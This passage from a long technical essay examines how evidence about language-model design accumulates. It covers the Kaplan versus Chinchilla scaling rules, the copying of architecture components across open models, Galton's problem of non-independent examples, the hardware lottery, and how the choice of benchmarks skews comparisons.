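| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
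| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. They estimated that budget at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, using a more detailed count than 6ND. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

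On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on all but one of their shared commonsense tests, although that model was more than seven times as large and was trained with nearly one and a half times as much compute.

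DeepMind's two models differed in more than the split between size and text. Chinchilla used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, and it had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. It also kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, had already reported that storing parameters at low precision hurt performance. Some of the 7.6-point gap on MMLU may come from these improvements.

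The smaller runs are cleaner evidence. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the model size they recommended with the size implied by Kaplan's analysis, and their own had a clear advantage.

The mistake wasted a larger share of compute at larger scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's could cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. For models on the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2022, the estimated factor is 4, a saving of about three quarters.

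### One analysis behind several models

By early 2022, GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had all combined very large size with short training. Their developers' papers suggest that this reflected something closer to one expert judgment than four independent ones.

GPT-3 was the first of these models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical, on the basis of Kaplan's analysis. Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and several others co-wrote both papers, so GPT-3 was an application of the analysis and not a test of it. It was a bold application, since GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments.

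AI21 Labs then copied much of GPT-3's recipe. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report following GPT-3's learning rates and batch sizes and partly imitating its mix of training data. They give no separate reason for stopping at 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Yet they departed from GPT-3 where they had grounds to. They used 76 layers instead of 96 because a recent theory favored a shallower, wider network, and they chose a vocabulary five times as large. The larger vocabulary made their tokens longer, so their 300 billion tokens covered about 39% more text than GPT-3's.

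Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describe their model as continuing the trend toward larger language models, and they assembled their training data largely with the methods of GPT-3 and one other project. One of them, Rewon Child, had also worked on Kaplan's paper. Much of the paper is about software for spreading a model over thousands of chips. Microsoft and NVIDIA develop such software and built the model partly to demonstrate it, which gave them little reason to ask whether a smaller model would have been better.

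DeepMind had the best opportunity to notice the mistake. It had plenty of unused text, since Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were only 12.8% of the dataset. But Rae and colleagues trained all six sizes in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens, just as OpenAI had done with all eight sizes of GPT-3. Comparisons within either family could show that a larger model was better when both were trained on the same amount of text, but not whether using the extra compute to train on more text would have helped more.

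This made the practice look well supported. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of 124 tasks, which seemed to confirm that larger models were worth their cost. However, an appendix to the Gopher paper noted that the largest model departed from Kaplan's power law and might be under-trained.

The later developers did not follow Kaplan's rule closely, either. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, so by Kaplan's exponent its developers should have trained it on about 31% more text, but they trained it on 10% less. Training on 300 billion tokens seems to have become a convention, separate from the analysis that first justified it.

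Because the later models copied the rule, they added little to the evidence from the first. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and others had worked on Gopher, which had followed the rule, and they published a corrected estimate about three months after the Gopher paper.

### Why Kaplan's estimate was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule Kaplan's team used to lower the learning rate. The schedule was the same for all models, regardless of how long they trained. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the team would have underestimated how well short runs could perform.

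Two later studies confirmed Hoffmann's exponents but found other causes for the disagreement. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers, which hold a small share of a large model's parameters but most of a small one's. One of its smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by the team's formula (12 × layers × width²), but the table for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens held another 6.4 million. In GPT-3, the same kind of table holds less than 1% of all parameters.

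Leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with the compute budget than it does. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study at small scale, counting parameters this way, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then removed the discrepancy by correcting three things, including the computing cost of the last layer, which Kaplan's team had ignored, and the tuning of the optimizer at each scale.

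The remaining correction was to warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at its usual batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after only 200 million tokens, an eighth of the way through that warm-up. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text appear to grow slowly with scale. After making all three corrections, Porian and colleagues got results that agreed closely with Hoffmann's. They also found that carefully lowering the learning rate, Hoffmann's explanation for the difference, was not essential.

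These errors arose in experiments on small models. Any company able to train a model with 178 billion parameters could have afforded to repeat those experiments.

### An error in the new rule

Hoffmann's formula also had a fault. With the constants that he and his colleagues published, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has about 40 billion parameters and trains on 2.4 trillion tokens. That is 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio they chose for Chinchilla.

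Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got significantly different constants. When they kept all the data points, β, which governs how quickly extra text reduces the loss, was 0.452 instead of 0.285. Their fit implies an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with the usual rule of 20. The constants are still uncertain, and the standard error for B is about five times the estimate.

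The form of the equation may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative with smaller prediction errors in most of its comparisons. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has still held up better than the equation, because Hoffmann's other two methods did not depend on the fit and later teams checked the result in different ways. Kaplan's rule had much less evidence behind it, even when its use in every large model seemed to support it.

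### Training for cheap use

Developers later trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In 2023, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports the ratio of training tokens to parameters for 257 models whose developers disclosed both numbers. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per parameter in use.

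These developers have a different goal, so they are not repeating the earlier mistake in reverse. Hoffmann's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, but a company that serves a model to the public also pays every time someone uses it. Processing a token in use takes about 2N operations, a third of the number needed to train on it. A model like Chinchilla would take as much computation to run as to train once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for users. A billion requests of 1,000 tokens each would take about a quarter as much computation as its training.

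A smaller model costs less per request, so it can be worth training for much longer than Hoffmann's rule suggests. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use to Hoffmann's formula and found that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models on more text. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at the highest ratios. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that long training is also worthwhile when a developer has the model attempt each question many times, because the repeated attempts multiply the cost of use.

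Today's medians are a badly misleading answer to Hoffmann's question, because they are between ten and 340 times the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. They are better evidence about how to build a model that is cheap to run, but even for that purpose the reasons behind them are unclear.

The smallest models have the highest ratios, which could be because developers built them to be cheap to run or because each developer trained every size of model on whatever text it had collected. At the median ratios, a model with 0.5 billion parameters would be trained on about 3.4 trillion tokens and one with 30 billion on 6.3 trillion, less than twice as much text for sixty times the size. The ratios alone don't show which developers calculated the best training length for each model and which reused the same dataset because it was convenient.

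## The shared components of open language models

Open language models, whose parameters anyone can download, have very similar architectures. Most combine pre-normalization, RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings and gated activations. All four may be common because they work well, but developers may also have copied them together, as they seem to have copied the 300-billion-token training length. The evidence varies considerably between components.

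### What the four components do

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks then process each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in Llama, Meta's family of open models.

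- *Pre-normalization* rescales the vector h before it enters a block F, so that h becomes h + F(norm(h)). The original transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, rescaled after the addition.
- *RMSNorm* does the rescaling by dividing h by the root mean square of its entries. The older method, layer normalization, also subtracts their mean.
- *Rotary position embeddings* encode word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares, through angles that grow with a token's position. The comparison then depends on how far apart two tokens are.
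- *Gated activations* belong to the feed-forward block, which computes two vectors from its input and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The usual version, SwiGLU, computes W₃(SiLU(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h). The Ws are learned matrices, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

### Learning from other developers' choices

Engineers rarely say explicitly that they infer a design's merit from its prevalence. Tatsu Hashimoto does so in a lecture on architecture for CS336, a 2025 Stanford course in which students build their own language model. He advises learning from the many models that others have published, then compares their designs and asks what they share, how they differ and what one can learn from this.

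Hashimoto trusts some consensus choices more than others. He presents pre-normalization as the one choice everyone agrees on. For gated activations, he cites fairly consistent gains in controlled tests. But he says another common choice, the head-dimension ratio, has "low to no validation".

That ratio concerns the attention blocks, which divide their work among several *heads*, each using shorter vectors. The number of heads multiplied by the length of each head's vectors usually equals the length of the model's main vectors, a ratio of 1. The original transformer already had this ratio, so models could share it because developers inherited it, even if none of them compared alternatives.

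Hashimoto's approach uses prevalence sensibly. Common practice gives engineers a short list of designs that at least work, and controlled tests then show which deserve more confidence.

### Testing the components in shared code

Narang, Chung and colleagues tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They implemented them all in one codebase at Google and kept nearly all the training settings fixed. Their baseline model had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens. Where possible, each modified version had roughly as many parameters as the baseline or needed the same number of operations.

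Most of the changes did not help, but RMSNorm and gated activations did. Some of the results were:

| Change to the baseline | Final loss | Language understanding score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | 71.66 | 3.50 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 3.68 |
| GeLU (not gated) | 1.838 | 75.79 | 3.58 |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 1.789 | 76.00 | 3.53 |
| GeGLU (gated) | 1.792 | 75.96 | 3.55 |
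| LiGLU (gated, with no other function) | 1.798 | 75.34 | 3.59 |

The losses are good evidence for gating. All five gated versions had a lower final loss than the baseline, and none of the six ungated alternatives did. Narang and colleagues also repeated the first eighth of training five times to measure how much the loss varied by chance. At that stage SwiGLU's loss was 0.055 lower than the baseline's, about eleven times the baseline's standard deviation. LiGLU also did well, although it multiplies the two vectors without applying any other function. This suggests that the benefit comes from the multiplication itself.

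The language understanding scores are less useful for judging gating. GeLU had the same final loss as the baseline but scored four points higher, a gain nearly as large as SwiGLU's.

RMSNorm reduced the loss less than gating did, but it also made training about 5% faster. A developer could reasonably adopt it for the speed alone.

The study by Narang and colleagues was not a fully independent check on gated activations, because Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU and GeGLU in 2020, was a co-author. Narang and colleagues also noticed that several of the other successful changes, such as mixture of experts, came from the codebase they used, and a change may work best in the software it was first written for.

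The same experiments provide some evidence about the head-dimension ratio. When the researchers varied the number of layers, they also varied the number of heads to keep the model's size constant, so the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 2. Final losses stayed between 1.831 and 1.857. Several things changed at once, so their effects may have canceled out. But the results don't suggest that a ratio of 1 is much better than nearby ratios, so its prevalence probably shows only that it is a safe choice.

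Narang and colleagues used prevalence as evidence themselves. To support their conclusion that many changes do not transfer to other software and tasks, they noted that few had been widely adopted. They reasoned that more developers would probably have adopted the changes if they transferred easily. This argument is fair for an old idea that many people have tried, but weak for a new one such as SwiGLU, which was only a year old when it did well in their tests.

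### Newer changes to a Llama-like model

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 more recent alternatives. Their baseline was a Llama-like model with 1.2 billion parameters that already included the standard components, such as SwiGLU and rotary position embeddings. The team trained every version on about 23 billion tokens and compared average scores on twelve tests. Three baseline runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

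Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, and six scored more than two below it. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. After a strict correction for this, two improvements remained: Softpick, which alters attention, and HybridNorm, which alters normalization. HybridNorm then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

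That failure is evidence for pre-normalization, since HybridNorm normalizes after the addition in its feed-forward blocks. Earlier work had found that normalizing after the addition can become unstable in deep networks. But Sandwich Norm, which normalizes both before and after each block, also worked, scoring slightly higher than the baseline at both sizes.

Pre-normalization also has a side effect, which developers adopt along with it. Sun and colleagues found that it lets a few tokens develop extremely large values inside the model, which can make the model harder to compress. They suppressed these values by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text.

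The case for SwiGLU in particular is weaker than the case for gating over older functions. In the Tencent experiments, GeGLU and ReLU² both did as well as SwiGLU. ReLU² is an ungated function that sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. It scored half a point more than the SwiGLU baseline, but the difference was not significant after the correction. The near-universal use of SwiGLU is therefore poor evidence that it is better than GeGLU or ReLU².

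Neither team tested rotary position embeddings. Narang and colleagues used a different position encoding in their baseline, and the Tencent team used rotary embeddings throughout.

The Tencent experiments may also favor the standard design. Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same settings. This avoids the weak baselines that had exaggerated the benefits of AdamW's rivals, but it can understate the benefit of a change that needs different settings.

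Their results at 3 billion parameters are weak evidence that the standard design could be improved. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best combined GeGLU with *QK-norm*, an extra normalization inside the attention blocks. However, the team ran this baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven differences.

### How often developers report their own tests

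Published reports contain little sign that developers tested the standard components they used. If every developer had done so, their agreement would represent many separate tests. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models for claims that part of a model's architecture or training was new, and for evidence that the new part helped.

Twelve reports made no such claim, and the other 28 made 73. Only 19 of the 73 claims (26%) had a controlled comparison, in which the developer trained the model with and without the new part and kept size, data and number of tokens the same. Another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Four reports had a controlled comparison for every claim. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentioned more than one training run or measured how much results varied between runs.

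These figures cover parts that developers presented as new, and Türkoğlu did not count tests of adopted parts. Controlled tests of adopted parts are probably rarer still, because developers have less reason to prove the value of something familiar. For example, the report on Mistral 7B highlights two attention methods from earlier work and credits their sources, but does not compare the model with a version that lacks them. The report on OLMo 2 gives the origin of each architectural change and also shows its effect.

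Developers may have run other tests and kept the results private, but an outside observer cannot assume that each new model adds a test. Türkoğlu likewise concludes that a model's success only weakly supports any particular change its developers made.

The exact counts are uncertain because language models coded the reports. Two models read each report and a third settled their disagreements, including how to classify seven of the 19 controlled tests. A script confirmed that the quoted passages existed, but no human has checked whether the models interpreted them correctly. The sample also excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, and the developers of those models may well publish even fewer tests.

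### Descent from Llama

Inheritance is easiest to see in code. Türkoğlu also examined the transformers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The library contains reference code for many of these models, each of which has three core pieces: attention, feed-forward, and the layer that combines them. Of 48 language-model architectures added to the library in 2025, 39 reused at least two of these pieces from another model, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023.

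Llama was the most common source. It supplied 80 of the 288 borrowed pieces, and 47 architectures used them. DeepSeek-V3 came next with 13.

These numbers overstate how much the copying of designs has grown. Around 2024, the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, so two models can share code even if their developers reached similar designs separately. Türkoğlu could not tell how much of the rise came from this change.

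In the library, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, which introduce QK-norm, and by an optional setting that is off by default. Google's Gemma uses GeGLU where Llama uses SwiGLU, and makes small changes to the token tables and RMSNorm. OLMo 2 also adds QK-norm and moves normalization from the input of each block to the output, so even pre-normalization is not quite universal.

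Sun and colleagues also describe Llama's design as a strong influence on Qwen and Mistral. Meta's report acknowledges that it assembled that design from ideas in earlier papers. Many teams therefore started from one team's selection from the literature. That selection may have been excellent, but forty later models that keep it do not all reflect separate judgments in its favor.

### Galton's problem

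Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in the late 1880s. Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and drawn conclusions from how often certain customs occurred together. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. Cases that share an origin are not independent data points, which is now known as *Galton's problem*.

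A standard formula shows how much shared descent can reduce the evidence. Suppose that each of n models either has a component or lacks it, and that the developers' choices for any two models have correlation ρ. The correlation would be 0.5, for example, if any two developers had a 50% chance of taking their choice from the same source and otherwise chose independently.

If each choice has variance σ², the variance of the average is

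σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With independent choices, it would be σ² ÷ n. The correlated sample is therefore as informative as a smaller independent sample of size

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 40 models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective size is 40 ÷ 20.5, or about 2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 40 models count as about eight, and no number of models could count as more than ten.

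The pattern of descent also matters, because a single common ancestor removes much more information than several separate ones. If the 40 models form eight unrelated families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each family, each family counts as 5/3 independent models, and together they count as about 13.

Nobody has measured the correlation for the components of open models, and the amount of shared code is not a substitute for it. The figure of two illustrates how severe the problem could be. The formula also measures only how well the sample shows what developers tend to choose, whatever their reasons.

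Biologists often account for shared descent by counting changes along a family tree instead of counting species. The same approach works for models. Departures from Llama are more informative than the components developers keep, because a developer who keeps a component may never have considered an alternative, while one who replaces it usually has a reason.

Qwen3's developers, for example, said they added QK-norm to keep training stable. In the Tencent experiments, three runs with QK-norm scored higher on average than three baseline runs, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). OLMo 2's developers had made the same change a few months before Qwen3. The two teams may have found it useful separately, or one may have learned from the other.

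### Components that several groups invented

Repeated invention is better evidence of an idea's merit than repeated copying, because each inventor has found a use for the idea in a different problem. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of AI systems that different research groups invented independently three to five times. It counts five inventions each for normalization, gating and ways of encoding position.

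Spiro also applied a stricter rule that counted only inventions in different fields of application by teams with no authors in common. Normalization and gating still had four inventions each. Gating, for instance, appeared separately in older language models that read text one word at a time, in feed-forward blocks, in image models, and in *state-space models*, an alternative to attention.

This evidence supports the general ideas behind the shared components more than the particular versions in use. The fact that gating was invented four times suggests that it is useful, but does not show that SwiGLU is better than GeGLU. Similarly, the existence of several forms of normalization does not show that RMSNorm should come before each block. An engineer can be quite confident that a model needs some kind of normalization but unsure which kind is best.

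The inventions may also be less independent than they look. Teams with no authors in common can still read each other's papers, and Spiro estimates that there are only about 20 major research groups. The list also doesn't count ideas that several groups invented and then abandoned, so it is hard to know how reliably repeated invention indicates a good idea.

Spiro's larger dataset contains 935 ablations from 161 papers. In 568 of them, researchers removed a whole component. Performance fell in 68% of those cases, changed little in 19% and improved in 13%. At face value, a component in a published model is much more likely to help than to hurt.

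However, published ablations are a selective sample, because researchers choose which ones to run and report, and they have an incentive to show that their own additions matter. Removing a component also tests only whether it is better than nothing. Judging its merit requires comparing it with the available alternatives, and it may be worse than one of them.

The data also need checking. Spiro, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, collected 140 of the results by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected results was an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the machine-extracted ones. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals of components, while the other set also included substitutions. But if those 140 are among the 568 removals, about 17% of the remaining removals must have improved performance.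 In that case, the gap must have another cause, such as extraction errors or a different selection of papers.

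## The transformer and the hardware it runs on

The components in the previous section are parts of the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use in some form. It was introduced in 2017 and soon displaced *recurrent networks*, which read text one token at a time. Its central operation, attention, suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers own. The transformer could be common because it is the better design, because it runs well on those chips, or for both reasons.

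### Why attention trains quickly

An older recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text, a vector h, and updates it with each new token x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network cannot start on its thousandth summary of the text until it has finished the 999th. A GPU can carry out thousands of multiplications at once, so steps that must happen in order leave much of its capacity unused.

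Attention has no such chain of steps. For each token, the model computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to t, and the weights depend on how well each key matches the query:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢvᵢ, where wₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ/√d)

and d is the length of the keys. During training the software already has the whole text, so it can compare every query with every key in one large matrix multiplication, the operation that GPUs do best. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, credit attention's highly parallel training with laying the computational foundation of modern language models.

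The drawback is that long inputs take a lot of computation and memory. Each time a layer applies attention to a text of n tokens, it makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000, so a text 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons. While the model is writing, it must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. If each of 60 layers stores 2,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a single conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 24 gigabytes.

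### Cheaper alternatives

*Sparse attention* reduces the cost by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent few thousand (a *sliding window*) or a set that a cheaper search picks out. *Linear attention* goes back to a running summary, this time in the form of a matrix S. In its simplest version,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The work now grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory stays constant. *State-space models* also carry a fixed-size summary, but take their update rule from the mathematics of systems that change over time. *Hybrids* combine several mechanisms, usually by using different ones in different layers.

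A summary of fixed size cannot retain everything. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying S by a key returns exactly the value stored with it. But at most 128 keys with 128 entries can all be at right angles to one another, so after 128 tokens the stored values must start to interfere. Newer versions control what the summary keeps and overwrites, which helps, but the model still cannot look up an individual earlier token as it can with full attention.

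Linear attention and state-space models can train in parallel, unlike older recurrent networks. Their updates are linear, so software can process chunks of a text separately and then combine the results. Researchers in effect redesigned the recurrent network to suit the GPU. These alternatives no longer have to train more slowly than the transformer, but the hardware still influenced which alternatives people developed.

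### The hardware lottery

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which include transformers. By 1989, researchers had both backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, and deep networks for recognizing images, but deep networks became a leading approach only after 2012.

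The ordinary processors of the period could do few operations at once, and they could not move data fast enough for networks with many layers. GPUs, developed for video games, could do many multiplications in parallel. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favored the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited rival methods based on logical rules.

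A count of AI projects in 1985 would have made neural networks look like a poor idea, partly because hardly anyone had a machine that could run them well. Large datasets were missing too, and Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that deep learning needs them. The network that made deep learning famous won a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images, with an error rate of 16.4%. The best rate in the two previous years had been 25.8%. Researchers in 1989 with GPUs but no such database might still have waited years for a convincing result.

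A similar process may be protecting the transformer today. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg give their personal view that there is a feedback loop. Methods that rely on matrix multiplication run efficiently on existing chips, so they come to dominate, and manufacturers then specialize chips even further for them. An idea that needs a different chip is hard to pursue. When Hooker made her argument, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to produce.

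Dotan and Milli describe a second loop, which involves how methods are compared. As deep learning rose, researchers increasingly judged methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. A method that learned well from small datasets could then rank lower even though its performance on those datasets hadn't changed.

### The reply from the "bitter lesson"

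The main reply to Hooker appeared a year before her essay, in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had ultimately won by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped until progress leveled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computation became cheaper. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg spell out an implication for the hardware lottery that they do not fully endorse. If the best methods are those that improve most with more computation, deep learning won fairly, and its fit to the hardware is part of what makes it good.

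For a developer choosing an architecture today, the reply is correct. Suppose architecture A needs a third fewer operations than B to reach the same quality, but a GPU runs B's operations twice as fast. B then finishes in three quarters of A's time, and anyone who owns GPUs should choose it. On a chip that ran both at the same speed, A would finish in two thirds of B's time. Developers with GPUs would pick B whether or not A would win on different hardware, so B's popularity has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question.

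B's popularity is equally weak evidence of how it would compare with other designs after equal investment. Engineers have spent years making transformers run faster, and a newer design may be slow only because few people have worked on its software, as was true of the optimizer Muon.

Sutton's history also doesn't show whether attention is better than its current rivals. His examples compare general methods with methods that build in human knowledge, whereas full attention, linear attention and state-space models are all general methods that learn from data. The cost of computation also falls at different rates for different operations. Matrix multiplication has become especially cheap because manufacturers designed chips for it. Even in Sutton's chess example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on special hardware.

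The history of neural networks gives each side some support. Neural networks succeeded once suitable chips arrived, which suggests that a good idea can survive a long period on the wrong hardware. But people know about this case because the chips arrived, and an equally good idea that never got suitable chips would look like a failure.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours removes much of the chip's influence on a comparison. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, used this approach at Google. They trained over 100 models with ten architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. For each architecture they also fitted a line to performance against compute, and a steeper slope means that the design gains more from additional compute. Some of the results were:

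| Architecture | Loss, base size | Loss, large size | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.75 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with a mixture of softmaxes | 1.70 | 1.56 | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolutions (no attention in the usual sense) | 1.95 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Performer (linear attention) | 2.23 | 2.16 | 0.25 |

At each size, these models needed similar numbers of operations, though the large convolutional model needed about 20% more than the large transformer. The Performer was far behind at the base size and improved little at the large one. Slow chips cannot explain that result, because the comparison does not depend on speed, and the large Performer completed more training steps per second than the large transformer.

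The plain transformer had the steepest slope but not always the lowest loss. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes only the output layer, had a lower loss at both sizes in the table. Both designs use attention, so this is evidence against the plain transformer's output layer, not against attention.

Tay and colleagues suggest that most leading models may have stayed close to the original transformer because changing it risked failure at large scale. Their experiments support this caution, but included only one linear-attention model, an early one. The training setup also closely followed that of T5, an existing transformer, so it may have suited the transformer best.

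Newer linear models are much stronger. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) introduced a version with a larger summary that outperformed transformers in language modeling. The purely linear models still did worse than the transformer at finding information in real text, as one would expect from a summary of fixed size, but a hybrid came close to the transformer's accuracy. The method's inventors ran the experiments, which included models of 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, very small by commercial standards.

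### The benchmark lottery

The winner of such comparisons can also depend on the tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method may seem superior because it suits the tests researchers have settled on. One of their examples is *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark for transformers that handle long inputs efficiently. It was designed to provide a common set of tasks because researchers had often chosen their tests arbitrarily.

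*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reprints the benchmark's accuracy scores for the original transformer and the Sparse Transformer, an early sparse-attention design. The last row of the table can be derived from the other rows.

| Task | Transformer | Sparse Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps (calculations on nested lists) | 36.37% | 17.07% |
| Text classification | 64.27% | 63.58% |
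| Document retrieval | 57.46% | 59.59% |
| Image classification | 42.44% | 44.24% |
| Pathfinder (tracing paths in images) | 71.40% | 71.71% |
| Average of all five | 54.39% | 51.24% |
| Average without ListOps | 58.89% | 59.78% |

The transformer leads by 3.2 points on the five tasks together but trails by 0.9 without ListOps. In the full ranking, Dehghani and colleagues found that BigBird, another sparse design, came first on the five tasks together, and that the Sparse Transformer came first without ListOps. Which design looks best therefore depends on whether ListOps is included, even though a developer who wants to classify long documents has little reason to care about nested lists.

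Dehghani and colleagues found the same problem in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 possible ways to choose four of the eight produced six different winners among more than 55 models. But some designs, including lightweight convolutions, never reached the top five in the sample of task selections the paper lists. Like the download counts in the Music Lab experiment, benchmarks seem to identify poor options more reliably than they rank good ones.

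The choice of benchmarks may also have helped the transformer spread. Seven of the eight tasks in the GLUE benchmark ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favors models that can apply attention across them. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one had used GLUE. If GLUE favored transformers for reasons that did not matter in practice, the results in all those papers would be biased in the same way.

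### MiniMax's return to full attention

Benchmarks can also mislead in the other direction, as the Chinese developer MiniMax found. Its models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. The company went back to full attention for M2, a 229.9-billion-parameter model it released in October 2025.

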